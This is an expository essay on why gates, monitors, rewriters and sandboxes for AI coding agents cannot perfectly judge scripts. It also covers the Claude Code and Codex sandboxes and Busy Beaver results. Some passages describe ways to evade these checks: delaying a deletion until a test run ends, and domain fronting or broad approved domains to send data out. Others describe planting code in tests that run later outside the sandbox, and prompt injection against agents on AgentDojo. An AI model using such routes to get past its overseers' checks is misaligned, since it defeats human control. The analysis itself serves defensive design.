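### A gate need not recognize every harmless script

Pérez-Acle turns this idea into a theorem. Let *P* be the set of all scripts that the policy permits, and let *O* be the scripts that the gate is obliged to admit, which all belong to *P*. If *A* is the set of scripts that the gate actually admits, it does its job when

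*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The gate must admit every script in *O* and no script outside *P*. It may admit or reject scripts that are in *P* but not in *O*. Pérez-Acle calls a set *A* of admitted scripts that meets this condition a *separator*, and proves that a gate that always reaches a verdict can meet the condition exactly when a decidable separator exists.

The proof is short. If a gate always reaches a verdict, anyone can find out whether a script is in *A* by submitting it, so *A* is decidable. Conversely, if there is a decidable separator, the gate can run the procedure that decides it and admit the scripts that get a yes. (If the gate may leave some scripts waiting forever, the separator only has to be confirmable.)

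If the gate must admit every harmless script, then *O* equals *P*, so *A* must equal *P* too. This is impossible for a rule such as "never touch `notes.txt`". But suppose the gate only has to admit scripts that consist of a list of deletions, write out each file's full name, and delete only permitted files. The gate can check the names against the policy. As long as each name refers to the file it appears to name, these scripts form a decidable separator.

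Any sound analyzer that always stops also passes a decidable subset of *P*. It cannot be complete, but it may still be adequate if it passes the scripts that people need. Whether it does depends on the task.

A crude separator can reject many programs that follow the rule. Pérez-Acle tested some on tiny finite models of programs, which can be classified exactly. A list that admitted only models that did not contain the forbidden operation let through 71.9% of the permitted models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For a rule about keeping a secret, a list that admitted only models that published nothing let through just 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. These losses come from the crudeness of the lists, not from undecidability. When he applied more careful methods to all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, they certified 98.2% for the safety rule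 and made no mistakes.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

The eBPF verifier is one of Pérez-Acle's examples of a separator in everyday use. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine, so the kernel analyzes each program before loading it. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, that its control flow is bounded and that it terminates on all inputs. It therefore gives a verdict on termination for every program, and avoids the halting problem by rejecting some programs that would terminate.

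The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks what values the program's variables can have. It can inspect at most one million instructions, according to eBPF Docs, up from 128,000 before Linux 5.2. An instruction counts again each time the verifier inspects it on a different path, so a program with many branches reaches the limit sooner than one without branches. Most programs never reach the limit, but as qmonnet notes in *Did you know?* (2023), the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly have to adapt their code to satisfy the verifier.

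The set of programs the verifier accepts has no simple description. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the only way to know whether it will accept a program is to try to load it. The kernel developers do guarantee that future versions will accept every program that earlier versions accepted.

*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) started from 936 reports, mostly from developers, and reproduced 235 rejections. Of these, 191 were fixed by changing the program's source. In the other 44 the source was correct, and the fix was to the compiler in 18 cases, the environment in 14 and the verifier itself in 12. Because the sample consists largely of problems that people chose to report, it doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs in general.

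Some false rejections come from branches that can never run. The verifier tracks both the known bits of a number and its range, and on a dead branch these can contradict each other. For example, the known bits might make the number even while the range contains only 7. In *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), the standard verifier missed such contradictions and rejected five safe programs because of unsafe operations on dead branches. A modified version skipped those branches and accepted all five. It agreed with the standard verifier on 5,563 other test configurations, including 1,514 that it was supposed to reject, so the change removed some false rejections with no sign of a loss of soundness.

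Analyzers still reject many safe programs. *Keel* reports that projects that let programs come with a proof of safety have gotten thousands of previously rejected programs accepted.

### Allow-rules for commands

Coding agents use a much simpler kind of list. In manual mode, Claude Code checks only the text of a command against saved rules such as `npm test *`, so the set of allowed commands is decidable. If a command matches no rule, the user gets a prompt, so a false alarm takes a moment of attention but doesn't block the work.

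A decidable set is a separator only if everything in it is permitted, and allow-rules can fail this condition. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file lists as its tests, so its effects, like those of the log script, can change after the user approves it. A command's name is also not always enough to tell what it does, since `find` normally lists files but deletes them when given the option `-delete`.

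According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. The user can then see which commands the rule covers, but not what effects they will have. A gate may also read a command differently from the shell that runs it, a problem Li examines in *ParseGap* (2026).

### Does Rice's theorem defeat governance by program analysis?

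McCann argues that no algorithm can decide which programs comply with a non-trivial policy, at least when agents can write arbitrary programs. He counts a program's trace as part of the function it computes, so Rice's theorem applies directly to the program's effects. On this view, better tools only give better approximations. McCann accepts that several layers of such tools can make a system safe enough for many uses, but holds that some risk will always remain.

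*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) proposes checking the requests programs make instead of the programs themselves. In the language it describes, programs can compute anything but can't cause effects directly. To send an email or write a file, a program has to produce a request that states the action and its target. A separate component checks the request against the policy and carries it out only if the policy allows it. Each request is finite data and each check always finishes, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the component from deciding whether to allow a request.

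McCann is right that no analyzer can decide compliance for every program, but this rules out only an analyzer that always stops and is both sound and complete. An analyzer can still always stop and be sound, meaning that it lets through no violation of the policy it checks. Rice's theorem implies only that such an analyzer will have false alarms. McCann writes that approximations have missed violations, false alarms "or both". A tool that has only false alarms leaves none of the risk he is worried about, unless the tool has a bug or the policy is wrong. He also grants that analysis may be decidable if agents write in a restricted language.

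His criticism is fairer to the analyzers people actually use. CodeQL and Semgrep missed many vulnerable samples, and sound analyzers that cover all of a widely used language are rare. Designers accept missed violations because users won't put up with too many false alarms, not because of Rice's theorem. Designers of a gate for agents can instead accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations, particularly if the agent can rewrite what the gate rejects.

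One drawback of checking requests rather than scripts is that a script may change files before it makes a request that is refused. If the log script were written in McCann's language, it would already have deleted `build/cache.tmp` and compressed the logs by the time it requested a connection to an unfamiliar host. An analyzer that rejected the script beforehand would have left all the files unchanged.

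## What can be settled by running a script that reading it cannot settle?

The proofs about `notes.txt` showed that running a script can confirm that it touches the file, but no method can always confirm that a script never does. Other people can also check a run that touches the file. If the file disappears after 5,000 steps in a throwaway copy of the machine, anyone can repeat those steps.

When a script's behaviour depends on its input, the tester can't wait for the run on one input to finish before trying the next, because that run may never end. The tester can instead interleave the runs, executing one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If the script deletes the file on any input, this method will eventually reveal the deletion.

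### Three kinds of requirement

Prohibitions are the easiest case because at least their violations can be confirmed. For the rule about the secret bit, neither violations nor compliance can be confirmed. Pérez-Acle proves the same for a third requirement, that a script eventually answers every input.

All three proofs rely on the fact that no method can confirm every case in which a program M never stops on an input *w*. The first two rows of this table recall the scripts for prohibitions and secrecy, and the third gives the scripts for answering:

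| Requirement | Script that complies exactly when M never stops | Script that violates it exactly when M never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete `notes.txt` | Simulate M on *w*, then delete the file. | Impossible, because every violation is confirmable. |
| Publish the same thing whatever the secret bit is | Simulate M on *w*, then publish the bit. | If the bit is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, simulate M on *w*, then publish 0. |
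| Answer every input | On input *n*, simulate M on *w* for *n* steps. If M has stopped by then, loop forever. Otherwise return 0. | On any input, simulate M on *w*, then return 0. |

The scripts about answering show how misleading tests can be. Suppose M stops after a billion steps. The script in the middle column then answers every input from 0 to 999,999,999 and no input after that, so a tester could try a billion inputs without seeing a failure. When the script in the right-hand column fails, it never answers, and a tester can't distinguish that from a slow answer, however long they wait.

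Secrecy and answering are also harder to check than prohibitions in a more precise sense. If a reviewer had a device that could always tell whether a program stops, they could check the prohibition on deleting `notes.txt` by asking about a program that runs the script and stops only at the first deletion of that file. Pérez-Acle proves that the device wouldn't be enough for the other two requirements. To check that a script answers every input, for example, the reviewer would need to ask about each of infinitely many inputs.

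In his experiment with 2.2 million random programs, running the programs for longer eventually exposed every forbidden operation, but it didn't fix the secrecy test. That test ran each program once with each value of the secret bit and compared what the two runs had published so far. At every limit from 64 steps up, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, all of which published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run had always published more than the other when the test stopped.

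### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle's second theorem describes exactly which requirements are confirmable. A finite record lists the first few visible events on each of finitely many inputs, such as "on input 0, the script read `config.json` and then deleted `notes.txt`". A script matches the record if its runs on those inputs begin with those events, whatever it does afterwards. By the theorem, a set of scripts defined by visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when some program can list finite records such that a script is in the set if and only if it matches at least one of them.

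If such a collection exists, a tester can run the script on the inputs in each record, interleaving the runs, and answer yes at the first match. For the converse, Pérez-Acle shows that every confirmable set meets two conditions.

One condition for a set of scripts to be confirmable is that doing more can't take a script out of it. Suppose script A is in the set, but script B, which does everything A does and then something extra, is not. We can write a script that behaves like A while it simulates M on *w* in the background. If M stops, the script continues like B, skipping whatever it has already done. This script is in the set exactly when M never stops, so the set isn't confirmable. The set of scripts that never delete `notes.txt` fails this condition, because a script that does nothing is in the set, and adding a step that deletes the file takes it out. The set of scripts that leak a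 secret fails too. A script that publishes a 1 only when the secret bit is 0 leaks the bit, but it no longer does if it also publishes a 1 when the bit is 1.

The other condition is that a finite part of a script's behaviour is enough to put it in the set. Suppose A is in the set, but no script that shows only a finite part of A's behaviour is. We can then write a script that, on input *n*, runs M for *n* steps, goes silent for good if M has stopped, and otherwise does what A does. If M ever stops, the script copies A on only finitely many inputs, so it is outside the set. Otherwise it behaves exactly like A, so again the script is in the set exactly when M never stops. The set of scripts that answer every input fails this condition, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

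The Rice–Shapiro theorem is an older, similar result about the functions that programs compute. If a set of computable partial functions is confirmable, then a function is in the set exactly when some finite part of its table of inputs and outputs is. "Returns 0 on input 0" meets this condition because one entry in the table settles it, while "returns something on every input" does not. Rice's theorem rules out deciding either property, but a reviewer could still hope to confirm the first. Pérez-Acle's version extends the Rice–Shapiro theorem to actions such as deletions and uploads, which aren't part of the function a program computes.

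He concludes that people who want evidence of compliance should require a script to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. The log script, for example, might have to copy `build/cache.tmp` to a backup folder before deleting anything. Once a run has shown the script making the copy first, nothing it does later can change that.

Running a script can confirm that it makes a backup, but the requirement has to be worded carefully. No finite record of runs can show that the script makes the backup on every possible input, though this hardly matters for a script that will run only once. The requirement must also exclude scripts that do nothing. If a script could comply by never deleting anything, a run couldn't confirm compliance, because a script that has deleted nothing so far might still do so later. Even after making the backup, the script may send the logs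 to the wrong host.

### Blocking the forbidden step

Nobody can confirm that an arbitrary script will never delete `notes.txt`, but it's easy to prevent the deletion. A *monitor* watches a script run and blocks a forbidden effect before it occurs. It compares the file's name with the rule before each deletion, so it doesn't have to predict anything. If the Goldbach script runs under such a monitor, the file is safe whether or not the conjecture is true.

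Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some event never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite point in a run. A monitor's decisions can depend only on what has happened so far in the current run. It can't allow an unacceptable action on the assumption that a later one will make up for it, because the script might end first.

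One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to track whether the script has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and blocks every message afterwards. This rule prevents a script from sending what it has read, but it is too strict for the log script, whose purpose is to read files and send them.

Secrecy is not a safety property. Whether an upload reveals a secret bit depends on what the script would have uploaded if the bit had been different, and a monitor doesn't observe that other run. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless behaviour.

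A requirement that something eventually happens is not a safety property either, because it could still happen no matter how long the wait has been. Adding a limit can turn the requirement into a safety property. No monitor can detect a violation of "line 4 eventually stops", but a monitor can enforce "line 4 makes at most five uploads" by blocking the sixth.

### Analyzers, monitors and rewriters

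*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) classifies policies by whether static analysis, monitoring or program rewriting can enforce them.

The policies that a static analyzer can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. One example is the policy that a program must stop within 100 steps on every input. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so there are finitely many cases to try.

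A monitor can enforce all of these policies too, since it can run the analyzer when the program loads. It can also enforce some undecidable ones. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program never writes to the disk's boot sector, which holds the code a computer runs when it starts. No analyzer can decide for every program whether it obeys this policy, but a monitor can look one step ahead and stop the program just before such a write.

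A monitor can enforce a policy only if it can confirm violations, but Hamlen and colleagues corrected earlier work by showing that the monitor also needs a response that doesn't itself break the policy. Suppose a script must remove its lock file before it ends, and the monitor can only end the script. If the script misbehaves while the lock file exists, ending the script breaks the lock-file rule.

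The monitor also has to detect the problem in time. In another of their examples, a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after giving it up. A monitor can detect a late use, but by then two programs may have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the signal whenever the program might use the resource again, and deciding this for every program would solve the halting problem.

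A rewriter changes a program before it runs. The new program must always comply with the policy, and if the original already complied, the new one must behave equivalently. A rewriter can do a monitor's job by inserting a check before each step, and it can also enforce some policies that no monitor can.

Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and the policy is that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A rewriter can enforce this by changing the program so that any listing of the directory omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and changes nothing if it would have ignored the file anyway, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind of program it was given. Running the program with and without the file and comparing the two runs doesn't work, because equivalent runs may not match step by step, and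 a monitor could wait forever for one run to catch up with the other.

Rewriting has limits as well. If programs count as equivalent when they stop on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program stops on at least one input. Given any program M, we can write a new program that receives a number *i* and an input *x*, runs M on *x* for *i* steps, stops if M has stopped, and otherwise loops forever. If a rewriter could enforce the policy, its version of the new program would stop on some pair of *i* and *x*, and a search would find one. We could then run M on that *x* for *i* steps. If M stops, it complies with the policy. If it doesn't, the rewriter has changed the new program's behaviour. It may do that only if the new program never stops on any pair, which means M never stops on any input. We could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program stops on at least one input,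 which no procedure can do.

| Policy | Static analyzer | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file weren't there | no | no | yes |
| Stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

"No" here means the mechanism can't enforce exactly this policy for all programs. An analyzer could still protect the boot sector by rejecting some harmless programs.

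A tester can confirm the last policy in the table by running the program on more and more inputs until it stops on one. So a requirement that testing can confirm may be impossible to enforce. The backup rule for the log script has one part that a monitor can enforce and one that it can only confirm. The monitor can block every deletion until a backup exists, but it can't make the script create one.

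### Payments that can't be taken back

Tool calls raise a further problem, because many of them are irreversible. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied a gate that allows or blocks each call before it takes effect. The gate has to prevent every violation, and it must never interfere with a sequence of calls that complies with the policy. Ray proved that such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it can recognize the permitted prefixes, meaning the sequences of calls so far that haven't yet broken the rule. (The policy must also permit at least one sequence.)

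Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient is enforceable, because the gate can keep a running total for each one and block any transfer that would exceed the limit. A rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access is also enforceable. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients has the right form too, but the gate needs a way to detect personal data in a message, and the theorem assumes that this detection is correct.

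A gate that can only allow or block calls cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must act on each payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the rule is broken and the money is gone. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that would have confirmed it. A mechanism that can also delay calls can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. That works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having gone through.

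Adding a limit helps less here than it did with the uploads. Suppose a rule requires the next call after a payment to be its confirmation. This is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by blocking every other call. But if the agent never proposes the confirmation, the payment stays unconfirmed, even though no forbidden call has occurred. It's better to require a confirmation before each payment, so that the gate can block any payment that lacks one.

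Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. Ray tested gates with a small agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack agents. In 949 runs per condition, a strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a paired comparison on 389 of the tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 only with it. For a more lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent's reactions to being blocked. Some may be due to chance if the agent doesn't act the same way every time. In either case, a record of what an agent does without a gate is not enough to predict what it will do with one.

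### Work left half done

Like McCann's request checks, monitors may step in only after a script has changed files, perhaps after hours of work. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may then have to undo a partly completed computation. A monitor also detects a violation only in a run where the violation is about to happen, which could be months after the script's first use.

Stopping a script halfway can be worse than letting it finish or never running it. For example, a script might rename 400 source files and then update every reference to them. If a monitor stops it after the renaming because the next step touches a protected folder, the project no longer works.

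Version control can reverse some of this damage. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, recommends frequent commits so that users can roll back in small steps. But a rollback restores only files that the repository tracks, and projects usually leave out caches and logs. If the log script deletes `build/cache.tmp` and a monitor then blocks the upload, a rollback probably won't restore the cache. A rollback also can't undo the upload of an archive to the wrong host.

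Another option is to hold back all effects until the script finishes, then apply or discard them together. If every run ends, this approach can enforce any policy that it can check on a completed run, including the rule about payments and confirmations. The log script could delete and compress files in a copy of the directory, and the user could inspect the result before accepting it. But when line 4 stops depends on a real response from the server, so the upload has to happen during the run.

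The drawbacks of running a script have to be weighed against the difficulty of judging it beforehand. Running it first on a throwaway copy of the files avoids damage to the real ones, but the test may take as long as the real run, and the real server may respond differently from the test one.

### Sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents already use monitors called sandboxes, which limit the files and hosts that a command can reach. Anthropic documents one for shell commands in Claude Code. By default, commands can read almost the whole computer but can write only in the working directory and its subdirectories. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved domains. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and any program it starts, so they block a forbidden deletion even if the agent hides it inside a Python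 program or builds the file's name from pieces.

In this sandbox, the first two lines of the log script run normally. Line 3 reads the host's name and tries to connect, and if the domain is new, the user gets a prompt. The user then doesn't have to work out where the script might send the archive, because the proxy has received the actual name. The Goldbach script would also run, and it could delete `notes.txt` if the file were in the working directory, because the default rule limits where scripts can write but doesn't protect particular files. Users can add a rule that protects the file.

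Codex is stricter about the network. According to OpenAI, commands have no network access by default and can write only in the workspace, which includes temporary directories. Commands need approval to go beyond these limits, so the log script would get no further than line 3 without it. Users can turn on network access and restrict it to a list of domains. For its own staff's use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, according to its *Running Codex safely*. The file and network limits apply on macOS, Linux and Windows, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox*.

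A sandbox can also remove a secret instead of monitoring what a script does with it. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available during environment setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. This resembles the rewriter's solution to the secret-file problem, since a script's output can't depend on a secret it can't reach.

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that lack the computing power to enforce a policy from mechanisms that can't observe the relevant events. Most of the weaknesses that Anthropic documents in Claude Code's sandbox are of the second kind. The sandbox's proxy checks the name of the requested host but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one (domain fronting). Approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can also let a script send data out, because anyone can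 have an account there. Claude Code's file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and rely on permission rules instead.

If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may propose running it again outside the sandbox. This normally requires the user's permission, so the user is again asked to approve a script whose effects nobody has worked out. Users can change both defaults.

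Some violations happen only after the sandboxed command has ended. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to a project can still modify its code. A script could add a harmful line to the project's tests without breaking any sandbox rule, and the line would take effect when a developer later ran the tests outside the sandbox. Codex blocks one such route by making the `.git` folder read-only even inside the workspace. That folder can contain hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically, for example when a developer makes a commit.

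## Do time limits, finite memory or simpler languages remove the limit?

The proofs about `notes.txt` use a script that can simulate any program, with no limit on time or memory. Real scripts have limited time and memory, and a gate can accept only scripts written in a language too simple to simulate every program. Each of these restrictions makes some undecidable questions decidable, but deciding them may take too long to be practical.

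### Time limits

Suppose the harness stops every script after *T* steps, where a step is one basic operation. A reviewer who has all the data the script will read can run it for *T* steps on a copy of the machine. If it hasn't deleted `notes.txt` by then, it never will, because the real run will end at the same point. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit also makes secrecy and answering decidable. The reviewer can check secrecy by running the script twice, once for each value of the secret bit, and comparing what it publishes within the limit. Checking that it answers *N* inputs in time takes *N* runs.

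If some of the data are unknown, a time limit at least makes the number of cases finite. Suppose the log script has time for at most five upload attempts. Line 4 either succeeds on one of those attempts or fails on all five, so there are six cases. But the number of cases can grow quickly. A script that reads 100 unknown bits may behave differently for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Even with a single case, the test takes as long as the run. A checker would be faster if it could work out the result from the text, as a reader can with line 1 of the log script. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can always do this. Let `passes(text, T)` be a checker that always finishes, returning False if the script with that text deletes `notes.txt` within *T* steps and True if it doesn't. Now consider this script:

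```python
import os
T = 1_000_000_000
if passes(own_text(), T):
    os.remove("notes.txt")
```

Here `own_text()` returns the complete text of the script, including the code of `passes`.

Let *t* be the number of steps that `passes` takes on this script. The script runs the same check, so it gets a verdict after about *t* steps and needs only a few more to act on it. Suppose it finishes within the limit of *T* steps. If the verdict is True, the script deletes the file, and if the verdict is False, it ends without deleting anything, so the verdict is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore take at least about *T* steps on this script, which leaves the script too little time to act on the verdict.

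A checker that simulates the script for all *T* steps is slow enough. When the simulated time runs out, the script is still waiting for its own copy of the checker to finish and hasn't deleted anything, so the checker correctly returns True. This verdict holds only if the harness stops the real run at *T*, because a script allowed to continue would get the same True from its copy a moment later and delete the file.

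Pérez-Acle's version of the bound allows for the fact that a checker may run more slowly inside another program than on its own. It is

*c* · *g*(*t* + ℓ) ≥ *T* − *c*₀,

where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write down the script and *T*, the function *g* describes how simulation slows a program down, and *c* and *c*₀ are constants that don't depend on *T*. In the usual mathematical model of a computer, *g* is linear, so *t* is at least a fixed fraction of *T* once *T* is large.

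Under this bound, raising *T* from a billion to a trillion adds only three digits to the script but multiplies the checker's work by a thousand. So no checker that is always right can run in time polynomial in the length of the script and the number of digits in *T*.

A checker that is much faster than the run must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. If such a checker is sound and treats "don't know" as a rejection, it rejects the script above, which is then harmless, so false alarms remain even with a time limit. Running the script for *T* steps in a sandbox that blocks the deletion also takes about *T* steps, so in the worst case a perfect check beforehand is faster than the sandbox by at most a constant factor.

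This bound applies only to the worst case. Many scripts are as simple as a fixed list of deletions, which a checker can settle almost at once.

If a fast check is just a short test run, an agent can exploit it with a crude script, without the checker's code. The script only has to delay the harmful step until the test has ended, and some delay works whenever the test is shorter than the real run. Suppose a gate tests scripts for a million steps and then lets them run for an hour. The agent can make the script count down from some number *d* before it deletes the file. In the simple language that Pérez-Acle used for his experiments, the deletion then comes at step 2*d* + 3, so counting down from 500,000 delays it until step 1,000,003, just after the test ends.

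Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, relies on such a limit. Each transaction has a budget for computation, called gas, and the program stops when the gas runs out, so nobody has to prove beforehand that it will end.

### Finite memory

A computer with *m* bits of memory, counting the bits that record which instruction comes next, can be in at most 2^*m* different states. A script that runs for more than 2^*m* steps without outside input must therefore return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. It will never do anything it hasn't done in the first 2^*m* steps. The halting problem is therefore decidable for these scripts, and so is the question of whether they delete `notes.txt`.

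Outside input doesn't change this. One can draw a graph with a point for every state and an arrow for every change that some input could cause, then look for a path from the starting state to a deletion. This analysis is easy and exact for very small systems. Pérez-Acle used graph algorithms to classify all 2,744 deterministic three-state models and found that 894 performed the forbidden operation and 1,850 never did.

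For anything larger, the number of states soon gets out of hand:

| Memory | Number of states | Time to run through them at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits can store little more than the file name `notes.txt`. The number of possible states for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 40 billion digits. The disk also counts as memory, since a script can save intermediate results in files and read them back.

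Most real programs never reach more than a tiny fraction of their possible states. The log script may hold gigabytes of log data in memory, but apart from the compression, hardly anything it does depends on that data, so a good analyzer can ignore it. But no analyzer can find a shortcut for every script. Applying the lower bound for time limits with *T* = 2^*m* gives a script whose length is roughly proportional to *m* and on which any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^*m* steps.

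Pérez-Acle also proves that such a checker needs almost as much memory as the scripts it checks. If it needed much less, a script with *m* bits of memory could contain the checker, run it on the script's own text and do the opposite of what it predicted. A checker on a small machine therefore can't be right about every script meant for a large one.

### How little code can be hard to judge

A gate might accept only short scripts to avoid hard cases. Only finitely many scripts fit within any maximum length, so a finite table of correct verdicts exists. But Pérez-Acle points out that no procedure can produce this table for every maximum length. If one could, a reviewer could judge any script by producing the table for its length and looking up the verdict.

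Research on the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how soon the table becomes hard to fill in. The problem concerns Turing machines with *n* states that work on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, the machine reads one cell. Depending on the symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and either enters its next state or stops. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before stopping if the tape starts with only zeros, not counting machines that never stop.

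Anyone who knew *S*(*n*) could decide whether a given *n*-state machine stops on this tape by running it for *S*(*n*) steps. If it was still running after that, it would run forever. So no procedure can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, though people can find individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that *S*(5), the largest number of steps a five-state machine can run before stopping, is 47,176,870. The complete instructions for such a machine fit into 44 bits, less than six characters of ordinary text. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs for this many steps, but proving that this is the maximum took until 2024.

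The instructions can be written in about 16.7 trillion ways. By leaving out redundant ones, the team reduced the problem to 181,385,789 machines, and the proof assistant Coq checked a proof that each machine either stops or runs forever. Most of the methods for showing that a machine never stops used over-approximation, as static analyzers do. These methods found a set of situations that included every one the machine could reach, and showed that the machine didn't stop in any of them.

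All the general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. According to the July 2026 edition of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, the whole proof now also exists in Lean. Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate everything except the proofs for two machines, and those were translated within two weeks.

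The sixth busy beaver value is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 608 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. The number is falling, and the September edition of BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), attributes much of that month's progress to AI.

Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, illustrates why the remaining ones are difficult. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. If odd and even numbers are about equally common, it almost certainly never stops, but nobody has proved this. Such problems are usually very hard. They resemble the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and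 adding 1.

Some six-state machines do stop, but only after an extremely long time. The notation 10↑↑*k* means a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below it, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The longest known run takes more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.1)) steps. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the much smaller record from 2022 has more decimal digits than the universe has atoms.

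Slightly larger machines can encode well-known mathematical problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues, 25 states are enough for a machine that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and 15 are enough for one that tests a hard conjecture by Paul Erdős in the same way. A machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms of mathematics, and stops if it finds one. Its instructions would take up about two kilobytes.

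Gödel proved that a consistent axiom system like ZF can't prove its own consistency. The 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts only if it finds one. So if ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from ZF's axioms. Likewise, if a script runs the same search and deletes `notes.txt` when it finds a contradiction, a reviewer could prove the script harmless only by assuming more than ZF's axioms.

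### Code without loops

If a language has no loops or any other way to repeat a line, every script in it stops. Each line runs at most once, so a 50-line script runs at most 50 lines. A script with 20 independent branches can have about a million paths, but a checker can go through them one by one.

To determine whether the script may touch `notes.txt` on some input, the checker must also work out which paths are possible. If the script only adds, subtracts and compares whole numbers, each path to the file has a list of conditions, such as "*x* + *y* > 10 and *x* < 3". There is a procedure that always determines whether some whole numbers satisfy such a list. The same procedure can determine whether two of these scripts behave alike.

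Adding multiplication makes the question undecidable, even without loops. Consider a script that reads several whole numbers, computes a polynomial from them and touches `notes.txt` if the result is 0. It may touch the file exactly if the polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no procedure can decide this for every such equation. The script stops after a few lines on every input, but there are infinitely many inputs. (This assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large, as they can in Python. With 64-bit numbers, there would be finitely many cases, though usually far too many to try.)

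### Loops with a fixed number of repetitions

A less restrictive language allows loops but fixes the number of repetitions when a loop starts. Theorists study this in a small language called LOOP. Its variables hold whole numbers from 0 up, and a program can set a variable to 0, add 1 to it, copy it, or repeat a block as many times as a variable's value. Changing that variable inside the block doesn't change the number of repetitions. Python's `for` loops over a `range` work the same way.

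Every LOOP program stops. A block without loops finishes, and repeating it a fixed number of times finishes too, so nested loops also finish. Line 4 of the log script has no direct equivalent in LOOP because it repeats until something happens, but LOOP can directly express "try the upload at most five times".

Knowing that a program will stop may not be worth much, however. This one computes 2^*n*:

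```python
x = 1
for _ in range(n):
    for _ in range(x):
        x = x + 1
```

The inner loop doubles `x`, and the outer loop repeats this `n` times. With `n` = 100, the program would need about 40 trillion years at a billion additions per second. A third loop around these two can produce towers of exponents. The eBPF verifier avoids this problem because it also limits how many instructions it will inspect.

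Knowing that a script will stop isn't enough to determine what it may touch. A version of the Goldbach script in this language could read a number *n* and check only the even numbers up to *n*, deleting `notes.txt` if it found an exception. It would always stop, but whether any *n* could make it delete the file would still depend on Goldbach's conjecture.

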